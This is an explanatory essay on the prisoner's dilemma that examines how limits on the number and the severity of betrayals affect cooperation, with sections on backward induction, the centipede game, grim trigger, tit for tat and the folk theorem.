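# The prisoner's dilemma with limited crimes: how the number and severity of betrayals affect cooperation

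## The game and the two ways a betrayal can be limited

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. It is the standard model of a conflict between individual and shared interests in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two firms setting prices can face this dilemma, and so can two rival states deciding how much to spend on arms. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, devised the game in early 1950 for an experiment on two of their colleagues. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The economist Rasmusen (2005), who republished Tucker's handout, dates it to May 1950.

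The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and are held in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges. Each cares far more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare, and must choose before learning what the other chose.

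Tanya can work out her choice without guessing Cinque's. If he stays silent, confessing spares her the token sentence. If he confesses, confessing gets her parole instead of the long sentence. She does better by confessing either way, and so does he. So both confess, and both serve more time than if both had stayed silent.

Without the story, the game is a table of payoffs. Staying silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". In each cell below, the first payoff goes to the player who chooses the row and the second to the player who chooses the column.

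| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | R, R | S, T |
| Row defects | T, S | P, P |

Each player receives the reward (R) if both cooperate, the punishment (P) if both defect, the temptation payoff (T) for defecting alone, or the "sucker's" payoff (S) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

In general terms, Tanya's reasoning is that defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it pays more whatever the other player does. It pays more against a cooperating partner because T > R, and against a defecting one because P > S. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since in every other cell at least one player is cooperating and would gain by switching. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better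 off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is such a change, because R > P, but neither player will make the move alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

Many researchers add a second condition, 2R > T + S. It matters most when the same two players meet repeatedly, because they could then take turns defecting. Each would average (T + S)/2 per round, and the condition makes that average lower than R. The condition also ensures that mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff in a single round, which is why Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, confine their experiments to games that satisfy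 it.

### Two games with the same order of payoffs

The four payoffs can take many different values, as two examples show. In the first, game A, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Grim, Au and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Robustness in Cooperation and Prejudice Reduction*, call this set of values the most studied point in game theory. It narrowly meets the second condition, since steady cooperation earns each player 3 a round, while taking turns betraying each other would earn an average of 2.5.

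Game B is the police-station story again with different sentences. The suspects have committed a murder, but unless one of them testifies, the police can prove only illegal possession of a gun. Possession carries one day in jail, and murder carries 20 years, or 7,305 days including leap days. Anyone who testifies gets one day off their sentence. If both keep silent, each serves one day. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 7,305 days. If both testify, each serves 7,304 days. Counting each day in jail as −1, the payoffs are T = 0, R = −1, P = −7,304 and S = −7,305.

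The order is the same as in game A, so defecting strictly dominates here too. Each prisoner saves a day by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify for this reason, they spend almost 20 years in jail. Most people find this conclusion much harder to accept in game B than in game A. People disagree about whether that reaction is a mistake or a sign that something is wrong with the argument from dominance.

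### Betrayals limited in number

"Limited crimes" is not an established term in game theory, and it can refer to a limit on either the severity or the number of betrayals. Game B limits severity, since a player gains very little by betraying their partner. When the number is limited, the players know which betrayal will be the last one possible.

A one-shot game is one that the players meet only once. In an iterated game, the same two players face the dilemma repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. Suppose that two partners plan exactly 100 crimes, and that after each one the police arrest them and make the offer from game B. (The example ignores that the sentences would outlast them.) A prisoner who testifies about crime 50 risks retaliation over crime 51, but nobody can retaliate after crime 100. This series has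 a known horizon, meaning that the number of rounds is fixed in advance and both players know it. Backward induction extends the reasoning about the last crime back to the first, so the lack of retaliation at the end may undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too.

The alternative is a series without a known last round. In the usual model, each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. δ can also be a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's, and the mathematics is nearly the same. The game approaches a one-shot game as δ nears 0 and an endless one as δ nears 1.

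The two kinds of series differ in whether the partners know beforehand which crime will be the last, and length has little to do with it. A series with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) crimes on average. If δ is 0.99, the average is 100 crimes, the same as in the planned spree, which is limited because its end is known. The partners have about a 37 percent chance of reaching the hundredth crime, but if they get that far, they are in the same position as at the start. Another crime will follow with probability 0.99, and a betrayal can still bring retaliation later. If δ is 0.5, the average falls to two crimes, but the partners still can't tell beforehand which will be the last, so even this short series is unlimited in the sense that matters for the game.

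### Betrayals limited in severity

The order T > R > P > S doesn't specify how far apart the payoffs are. Payoffs that record only which outcomes a player prefers are called ordinal, and they give no basis for calling a betrayal large or small. The dominance argument uses only the order, so it would still hold if betrayal shortened a prisoner's sentence by just one second. Measuring severity requires cardinal payoffs, where the distances between payoffs also matter.

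Four distances are relevant, and in ordinary speech "a small betrayal" could refer to any of them.

| Distance | Meaning | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − R | gain from defecting against a cooperator | 2 | 1 day |
| R − S | harm to the cooperator | 3 | 7,304 days |
| R − P | loss to each player if cooperation collapses | 2 | 7,303 days |
| P − S | cost of being the only cooperator | 1 | 1 day |

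A player has two selfish reasons to defect, which Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calls greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the extra payoff from defecting against a partner who cooperates. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a partner who also defects. R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate rather than both defect. In a repeated game, a defection puts that gain at risk in every later round, because the partner may respond by never cooperating again.

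In game B, greed and fear are both worth one day. Keeping silent adds one day to a prisoner's own sentence whatever the partner does, and always takes 7,304 days off the partner's. The game therefore has the structure of a simple exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other would value more, and each decides separately whether to hand it over. If each player values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k greater than 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Game B is the case where k is 7,304. Game A does not fit this pattern, because defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

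The figures in the table depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The gain from testifying in game B is 1 if sentences are counted in days and 24 if they are counted in hours, but the prisoners' situation is the same. Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which payoffs are larger, which choice is dominant, the equilibrium, or whether 2R > T + S holds. It also doesn't change the ratios of the differences between payoffs, so severity can only be defined by these ratios. Game B would be the same game even if a legislature cut every sentence to a thousandth of its length, so that murder carried about a week and possession 86 seconds, though the stakes would be trivial by comparison.

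Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use this fact to reduce any prisoner's dilemma to two numbers. They subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P, so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. The other two payoffs become 1 + g for betraying a cooperator and −ℓ for being betrayed, where the gain is g = (T − R)/(R − P) and the loss is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). In game A, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. In game B, both are 1/7,303, or about 0.00014.

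Real players might respond to the size of the stakes even though it plays no role in the theory. In data from 15 papers on one-shot and repeated games, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the original scale of the payoffs had no statistically significant effect on cooperation once g and ℓ were accounted for. They also point to an experiment in which stating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference to cooperation. This is good support for leaving out the scale of the payoffs when the stakes are ones that laboratories can afford, but those are far smaller than 20 years in jail.

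Some common measures of severity are less robust. Gächter and colleagues express the temptation as a percentage, (T − R)/T, and treat the other distances in a similar way. They note that these percentages stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by a constant, but change when a constant is added, such as a fee paid to every participant for turning up. In game A the temptation is 40 percent. If each player gets 10 extra points whatever happens, it falls to about 13 percent, although the incentive to defect is the same. The formula is undefined for game B because T is zero.

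When only the ratios between payoffs matter, the defector's gain (T − R) and the victim's harm (R − S) are not independent, because they add up to T − S, the full range of payoffs in the game. In game A, the gain is two fifths of that range and the harm is three fifths. In game B, the gain is 1/7,305 of the range and the harm is the rest. A smaller share for one means a larger share for the other, so no betrayal in a two-move game can be small in both. Shrinking the gain and the harm together only rescales the payoffs, which leaves the game the same. A betrayal can have both a small gain and a small harm only in comparison with something outside the payoff table, such as other dealings between the two players or a worse betrayal that was also open to them. People who argue about whether to let a minor offence pass usually have this kind of comparison in mind. Game B is a poor guide to it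 because only the defector's gain is small there.

The best-known attempt to put the incentives into a single number is the K-index, which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah used in their research on the game in the 1960s and which Rapoport took up in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967). It divides the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the full range of payoffs:

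K = (R − P)/(T − S)

K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the payoffs favour cooperation more. Rescaling does not affect it. K equals 1/(1 + g + ℓ), so it falls as either greed or fear grows relative to the common stake. It is 2/5, or 0.4, for game A and 7,303/7,305, or about 0.9997, for game B.

Adding greed and fear together also loses information. A game with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 has a K-index of 0.4, the same as game A, but the gain from exploiting a cooperator is 1 instead of 2, and the loss from being the only cooperator is 2 instead of 1. A player who mostly worries about being exploited therefore has more reason to defect in this game than in game A, while the reverse is true for a player who is mostly tempted to exploit. Gächter and colleagues raise this objection and cite several studies in which cooperation differed between games with the same K. Researchers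 have proposed many other indices. In *A Taxonomy of Prisoner’s Dilemma Indexes*, Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared them and found that many are mathematically the same, although they look different. This left six families, which they connect with prosociality, greed, fear and risk.

All of this assumes that the payoffs already include everything the players care about, which is a demanding assumption for game B. Hashidate models an altruistic player as one who values an outcome at their own payoff plus a fraction α of the other player's. If the partner cooperates, such a player prefers to cooperate when α exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), the ratio of the gain from betrayal to the harm it does. In game A, α must exceed two thirds, which is a lot of concern for a stranger. In game B, α need only exceed 1/7,304, and the same threshold applies when the partner testifies, because testifying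 brings the same gain and does the same harm whatever the partner does. A prisoner who would give up one day of freedom to spare an accomplice 20 years is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the puzzle about game B applies only to two people who would each refuse to do so.

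## The case for defecting however small the gain and however long the series

Suppose Tanya and Cinque, the two bank robbers, face the sentences of game B, where testifying takes one day off a prisoner's own sentence. Tanya thinks Cinque will keep silent with probability q. Her expected sentence is q + 7,305(1 − q) days if she keeps silent and 7,304(1 − q) days if she testifies, so testifying saves her exactly one day whatever q is. She doesn't have to estimate q, or know whether Cinque is rational or even what his payoffs are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for defecting in a single round requires only that each player knows their own payoffs.

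The size of the gain is irrelevant too, since only the order of the payoffs matters. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, the philosopher Hausman (2015) illustrates this with a game whose payoffs run from 1 to 4. Changing one player's 4 to 12, the other's 4 to 12,468 and both 1s to −36 makes no difference to the game. Anyone who accepts the argument when betrayal saves 20 years in prison therefore has to accept it when betrayal saves a day, or explain why a rational person would turn down a certain gain because it is small.

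The 20 years that make game B so disturbing do not affect Tanya's choice. She would prefer mutual silence to mutual testimony, but she cannot choose between them because she controls only her own decision. Her silence shortens Cinque's sentence rather than her own, and she cannot control whether he stays silent to shorten hers. In *Why all the fuss*, the economist Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. He would silently answer that he was not everybody. He thinks Spinoza and Kant made the same mistake as his mother, and he calls the analysis of the game "trivial".

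His answer assumes that Tanya's choice is independent of Cinque's, so q is the same whether or not she testifies. Some philosophers reject this assumption for players who reason alike or can read each other's intentions, but it is much harder to reject for two strangers in separate cells.

### Whether conscience can outweigh a small gain

Many people would keep silent in game B simply because they would accept a day in jail to spare somebody 20 years. Game theorists reply that the payoffs already include any concern for the other prisoner, so a prisoner who feels this way is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

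Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, thinks the usual story hides this point because people can't make themselves completely selfish for an exercise. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), he therefore replaces the accomplice with a machine that values only the number of paperclips in its universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that the machine can turn into paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of the supply.

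| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here humans have a moral reason to defect. If the machine cooperates, cooperating in return means letting a billion people die for the sake of two paperclips. Yet humans and machine both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma.

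The gain from defecting in this example is enormous, but the same approach works when the gain is small. Suppose that humans save one extra person by defecting, whatever the machine does, while the machine's cooperation would save 7,304 people. The machine's payoffs are in paperclips, in the same proportions. This is game B with lives in place of days. Saving the extra person no longer looks petty, but if both sides defect, 7,303 people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved.

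In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that game theory courses already teach this. The entries in the table "are supposed to sum up everything you care about", including the other player's fate, but students keep taking them to mean money or years in prison. Another reader noted that two players who each weighed the other's payoff equally with their own could never be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each outcome would be worth the same to both of them, but the dilemma needs outcomes that are good for one player and bad for the other.

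Binmore goes further and treats payoffs as a record of what players would choose, so defection in a prisoner's dilemma follows by definition. Lehtinen (2011) sets out Binmore's reasoning in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. The theorist first asks what Tanya would do if she knew that Cinque was going to keep silent. If she would testify, the theorist assigns a higher payoff to testifying in that case. The theorist then asks what she would do if she knew that Cinque was going to testify. If she would testify either way, consistency requires her to testify when she doesn't know what he will do. If she keeps silent after all, the payoffs were wrong and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

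Lehtinen agrees that rational players defect but thinks this is the wrong way to show it. Tanya never gets to choose between all four outcomes, so her choice in the game can't reveal how she ranks them. Asking what she would do if she knew Cinque's choice puts her in a different game. If such hypothetical choices count, her choice of mutual silence over mutual testimony would also count. Hausman similarly objects that each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but no choice open to that player could express this preference.

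These objections are convincing, and they strengthen the case for defecting. If defection followed from the definition of the payoffs, "rational players defect" would be useless as advice. Without that definition, it is a claim about rationality, that nobody should choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other player does. The claim still applies to fewer real cases than it might seem to. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate*, grants that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, though very few regularly make large ones. One day in jail is a small sacrifice, so by his own account game B would not be a prisoner's dilemma for many real suspects.

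### Backward induction over 100 crimes

According to a classic argument, the threat of retaliation can't give selfish prisoners a reason to keep silent if they know when the series will end. The argument is older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's story of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer expects that if he helps today, his neighbour will have nothing to gain by helping tomorrow. He therefore stays at home, and both lose their harvests.

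Tanya and Cinque can reason in the same way about their spree of 100 crimes, starting from the end.

1. After crime 100 there is nothing left to protect. Whatever has happened before, they face game B once, and both testify.
2. At crime 99, both can foresee this. Each will serve 7,304 days for crime 100 whatever they do now. That adds the same amount to every cell of the table for crime 99, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so both testify again.
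3. At crime 98, the sentences still to come add up to 14,608 days whatever they do, and both testify.
4. The same step takes them back to crime 1. By then the later sentences add up to 723,096 days, and neither prisoner can shorten them by keeping silent now.

Each prisoner therefore serves 730,400 days, or about 2,000 years, when they could have served 100 days. Every step of the argument relies on saving just one day, and the same argument applies to a spree of a million crimes, with more steps.

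As in a single round, the conclusion is to defect, but dominance alone does not establish it. Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that always defecting is not a dominant strategy in a finite series, because a different reply does better against some of the other player's strategies. Suppose Cinque follows grim trigger, keeping silent until Tanya testifies once and then testifying every time. If she always testifies, she goes free after crime 1 and serves 723,096 days for the rest. If she keeps silent until crime 100 and then betrays him, she serves 99 days. Backward induction therefore has to show that a rational Cinque would not carry out this strategy.

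In every Nash equilibrium of the series, both players defect in every round, but their strategies can include odd plans for situations that never arise. In Rasmusen's example, one player always defects, and the other does too but would switch to permanent cooperation if the first ever cooperated ten times. Carrying out that plan would be a mistake, but it doesn't affect the second player's payoff because the first never cooperates. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975, suits this argument better because it excludes such plans by requiring that strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history of play. The steps above cover every history, since the reasoning at each crime doesn't depend on what the prisoners did before. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, no matter what has happened.

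### When the players don't know which round is the last

Real partners seldom know in advance how many dealings they will have. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that this may not matter, and Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, put the argument in mathematical form. The argument requires only that both players know some upper limit on the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on. If they reached that limit, they would know the round was the last and would defect. They would also defect in the round before it, because cooperating then could not change what they did in the last round, and the induction would run back to the start as before.

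Upper limits on the number of transactions are easy to find. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shopkeeper called Jones can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so he and his customer Smith will certainly have fewer than a trillion transactions. If Kavka is right, such a limit is enough to stop selfish people from cooperating in almost any real relationship.

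Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, objected that Carroll's model is really a finite series, and proposed one in which each round has some probability of leading to another. But their model does not exclude backward induction. If the players know all these probabilities from the start, and the probabilities fall low enough and stay low, the players can work out a round at which future gains no longer justify cooperating. They will defect in that round, and the induction can begin there.

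Unlike in a single round, the size of the gain matters here. In game B, betrayal saves one day and can add at most 7,304 days for each later crime, so a prisoner can be sure that betrayal is the better choice once the expected number of further crimes falls below 1/7,304. In game A, a defection gains at least 1 point and can lose at most 4 points in each later round, so the threshold is 1/4. The smaller the gain compared with the possible loss, the longer the players have to wait for a round from which to reason backwards, but once they find one, they reach the same bleak conclusion.

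The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that these arguments assume players have implausible knowledge. In the usual model of an open-ended series, the chance of another round never reaches zero, so there is no upper limit. If there is a limit and Smith and Jones know every continuation probability, they also know the exact moment after which they can't meet again, say noon on 10 June 2030, and so they are in a series with a known end. Kavka's argument was attractive because of the idea that people know some generous limit without knowing the true one, which is inconsistent with their knowing all the probabilities. Becker and Cudd's version requires Smith and Jones to work out the precise day on which their relationship stops being worth a small sacrifice, and to be confident that the other has made the same calculation. Few shopkeepers and customers meet these conditions, although the mathematics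 is sound.

### The charge that backward induction undermines itself

Even with exactly 100 crimes, the case for defecting depends on what the players believe about each other. At crime 99, Tanya must believe that Cinque will act rationally at crime 100. At crime 98, she must believe that at crime 99 he will believe she will act rationally at crime 100. Each earlier crime adds another layer of belief, so there are 99 layers at crime 1. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which covers every layer. It means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

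In his sequel, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky accuses people of inconsistency if they accept defection in one round but look for excuses to avoid it in 100. Several readers replied that defecting in a single round requires no belief about the other player's rationality, while the argument for defecting throughout the series needs all 99 layers of belief about rationality. Their reply seems right, and early cooperation can be rational in models that weaken even a distant layer.

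The players also have to keep these beliefs despite evidence against them. Suppose Tanya and Cinque have both kept silent for 98 crimes. According to backward induction, Tanya should now be certain that Cinque will testify, although he has never done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others, with noticing how strange this is.

Much of the debate about the problem uses a simpler game, the centipede, which Rosenthal introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). One version starts with a stack of five one-dollar bills. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns removing one or two bills, which they keep. The game ends when somebody takes two or the stack runs out. Taking one bill is like cooperating, since it leaves more for later, and taking two is like defecting.

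| Who first takes two bills | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, on move 1 | $2 | $0 |
| Bob, on move 2 | $1 | $2 |
| Ann, on move 3 | $3 | $1 |
| Bob, on move 4 | $2 | $3 |
| Nobody | $3 | $2 |

On move 4, Bob does better by taking $2. Ann should therefore take $2 on move 3, so Bob should take $2 on move 2, and so Ann should take $2 on move 1. She leaves with $2, Bob gets nothing, and $3 stays on the table.

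Suppose Ann takes only one bill on her first move. Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, consider what Bob should conclude. If backward induction is sound, a rational Ann would have taken two, so Bob may doubt that she is rational. He may instead doubt that she thinks he is rational, or that she thinks he thinks she is rational, and so on. Any of these doubts could destroy the shared belief in rationality that the argument for taking two depends on.

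*Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction* (Bicchieri, 1989) is one of the best-known statements of the objection that the standard assumptions are self-defeating. If a rational player can make her partner doubt her rationality by cooperating, and this doubt leads him to cooperate for most of the series, she does better by cooperating. The assumptions would then imply both that she should always defect and that she would gain by sometimes cooperating.

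The charge is especially serious when betrayals are limited in severity. In game B, keeping silent at crime 1 adds one day to Tanya's sentence, and each later crime at which this leads Cinque to keep silent takes 7,304 days off it. Her silence is worth trying if it has even a 1 in 7,000 chance of winning his cooperation once. To rule it out, she must be almost completely certain how he would react to something that, according to the theory, no rational partner would ever do.

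Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, rejected as unjustified the assumption that players will keep believing in each other's rationality in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* offers a reconstruction that requires only that the players not believe they will be irrational later. A decision to defect creates a presumption about later behaviour, which new evidence can overturn. This makes it easier for two rational players to settle on constant defection at the outset, but it gives much less guidance to a player who has just seen her partner cooperate, since that evidence might overturn the presumption.

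In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, Bicchieri argues that common knowledge of rationality makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in play, but that players can reach the backward induction solution with less knowledge. The last player only has to be rational, the player before has to know this, and each earlier move requires one more layer of knowledge. On this view, the inconsistency comes from assuming that every player has all the layers at every stage, including stages they could reach only if somebody had acted against the theory.

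### Aumann's defence

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, they will reach the backward induction outcome in any game where they move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The proof assumed that players would act rationally even at points they knew play would never reach. Binmore and other critics objected to this assumption.

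*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) shows that Ann will take two bills immediately if, when play begins, the players have common knowledge that each will choose rationally at any point play actually reaches. The proof considers the last move that play could reach under this condition. Suppose that it is move 3 in the game with five bills. Bob then knows on move 2 that if he takes one bill, Ann will end the game on her next turn and leave him with $1. He would get $2 by ending it himself, so a rational Bob would do that, and play could not reach move 3. The same reasoning rules out every move except the first.

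This argument avoids the paradox because it doesn't depend on what Bob would think if Ann did something irrational. It also works for the crime spree. Suppose it is common knowledge that nobody will keep silent after some crime k. A prisoner who keeps silent at crime k could serve one day less by testifying, and the partner can't retaliate, because the partner was going to testify at every later crime anyway. So nobody keeps silent at crime k either, and repeating the argument for each earlier crime shows that nobody ever keeps silent.

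Aumann's theorem is correct, but its conditions are strict. Knowledge here means absolute certainty, and Aumann warns that even a belief with probability 1 is not enough. The theorem also does not show what would follow if a player cooperated, because the condition would then be false. Ann needs to know what would follow to decide whether taking two bills is wise, so the critics can accept the theorem and still deny that it gives her a reason to defect.

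Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, tries to supply the missing answer by strengthening the conditions to cover what players would do and know if earlier rounds had gone differently. Ideal players who meet these conditions would still expect defection after 98 rounds of cooperation, so the induction holds. Sobel stresses that this has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. Ordinary players treat a long record of cooperation as evidence about what their partner will do next.

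Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, shows when such evidence matters. He assumes that players commonly believe each other to be rational and learn nothing about one opponent from watching another. If each player moves only once, and the game has no relevant ties between payoffs, only the backward induction strategies survive. If players move more than once, other outcomes may survive too, because a player can learn about an opponent's later moves from the earlier ones. In a centipede with a different person at every move, Bob would learn nothing from Ann's surprising generosity about the person who moves after him. On the spree, Tanya faces the same partner 100 times, so the case for defecting is open to doubt for the first 99 crimes. At crime 100 she has no later moves to predict, so she again needs to consider only the one-day gain.

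## The case for cooperating when the future is open

Backward induction starts from a known last round. If Tanya and Cinque never know that a crime is their last, the induction cannot start, and either can always answer a betrayal at the next crime. Many game theorists conclude that selfish players can rationally cooperate in an open-ended series.

John Nash made this point almost as soon as the game was devised. Flood and Dresher discussed their experiment with him, and the published report includes ten sentences of his comments in a footnote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished there between a series of fixed length and an open-ended one. He also noted that an open-ended series has an equilibrium in which both players follow the strategy now known as grim trigger.

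### How much future it takes to deter a betrayal

Suppose both prisoners follow grim trigger, and Tanya considers testifying at today's crime. She would gain T − R today. From the next crime on, Cinque would testify every time, so she would get P instead of R at each later crime. If each crime leads to another with probability δ, the expected number of later crimes is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Betrayal therefore brings no net gain if

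T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When this condition holds, two grim triggers form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Once either prisoner has testified, each expects the other to testify at every later crime. Testifying is then the best reply, so neither has a reason to abandon the threat.

In game A, a defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round, so δ must be at least 0.5. In game B, testifying saves one day now and adds 7,303 days at each later crime, so δ must be at least 1/7,304, or about 0.00014.

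The condition depends on the betrayer's gain and on what both players lose if cooperation collapses, but not on S, the victim's payoff. If S in game A fell from 0 to −1,000, the threshold would still be 0.5. An open future is therefore good at deterring betrayals that bring the betrayer little, even if they are ruinous for the victim.

Game theorists call δ the "shadow of the future". Some use it to explain why people are more courteous in a village than in a big city, or tip better in restaurants near home. In game B, almost any δ is enough to sustain cooperation. With δ at 1/7,304, the series lasts only 1.0001 crimes on average, yet neither prisoner can gain by betraying a partner who follows grim trigger.

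If the same two prisoners plan exactly a million crimes, backward induction still implies that they will testify at every one, because a penalty of 7,303 days deters nobody if the partner was going to impose it anyway. In the open series, there is always some chance of a later crime at which Cinque would keep silent if Tanya did so today. The less she gains by testifying, the smaller that chance needs to be to keep her silent, but with no such chance she would testify for even the smallest gain.

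### Why tit for tat needs more patience

Tit for tat punishes less severely than grim trigger. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, so a player who defects once can restore cooperation by accepting one round of retaliation. If her partner plays tit for tat, Tanya has two alternatives to staying silent every round.

She can testify every time. Cinque then testifies at every crime after the first, just as he would under grim trigger, so the same threshold applies. Or she can testify once and then keep silent while he retaliates. That gains her T − R now and costs her R − S at the next crime, and she can repeat it as often as she likes. Tit for tat is an equilibrium with itself only if neither plan pays:

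δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S)

In game A the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so tit for tat requires a δ of at least 2/3. A player whom permanent punishment would deter may still find an occasional defection worthwhile when the punishment is brief. In game B both fractions are 1/7,304, so tit for tat requires no higher a δ than permanent punishment does.

Tit for tat has another weakness. Suppose both prisoners follow it, but Tanya testifies once. Cinque retaliates at the next crime, she retaliates for that, and they take turns betraying each other forever. In game A this gives each of them an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Cinque would do better to ignore the first betrayal whenever δ is above (T − R)/(R − S). Players patient enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium are therefore generally too patient to want to carry out its threat, so tit for tat is not, in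 general, subgame-perfect. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently, which is why later researchers looked for more forgiving strategies.

### The folk theorem permits almost anything

These two strategies are among infinitely many that can form an equilibrium in an open series. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. In 1971 James Friedman proved a strong version, in which players who care enough about the future can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this in 1986 to payoffs above the minimum that each player can guarantee whatever the others do. Both results concern subgame-perfect equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma both minimums equal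 P, since a player can guarantee at least P by always defecting but can't get more than P if the partner always defects.

The theorem shows that mutual cooperation can be rational, but so can much worse outcomes. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ. If players are patient enough, cooperating in half of the rounds, or in one round out of a hundred, can also be an equilibrium.

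Some of these equilibria are exploitative. Suppose that in game A, Tanya defects in every second round while Cinque always cooperates, and that any departure from this pattern leads both to defect for ever. She averages about 4 a round and he averages about 1.5. If δ is 0.9, neither can gain by deviating. Cinque accepts this because his only alternative is mutual defection, which would give him 1 a round. If the players could hurt each other more than they do by defecting, some equilibria could be even worse for them than mutual defection.

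This is a serious objection to the claim that an open future makes cooperation rational. Advice to play an equilibrium strategy is useless when nearly every pattern of play belongs to some equilibrium. The theorem is also not much help in predicting what people do. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points to experiments going back to 1978 in which the theorem's condition poorly predicted whether people cooperated.

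### Choosing an equilibrium when trust is uncertain

One approach is to ask which equilibrium players would choose if they were unsure what the other would do. The usual analysis is limited to two plans for the series, grim trigger and constant defection. The table shows a player's expected total in game A when δ is 0.75, which means the series lasts four rounds on average.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
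|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Two players who follow grim trigger each get 3 points per round over an expected four rounds. A player who always defects against grim trigger gets 5 points in the first round, then 1 point per round over an expected three more rounds.

Defection no longer dominates. Each player does best by matching the partner's choice, and both prefer the equilibrium in which they cooperate. A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to hunt hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag is the best choice if a hunter is confident that the other will stay. The players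 therefore need to trust each other, but they can cooperate without acting against their own interests.

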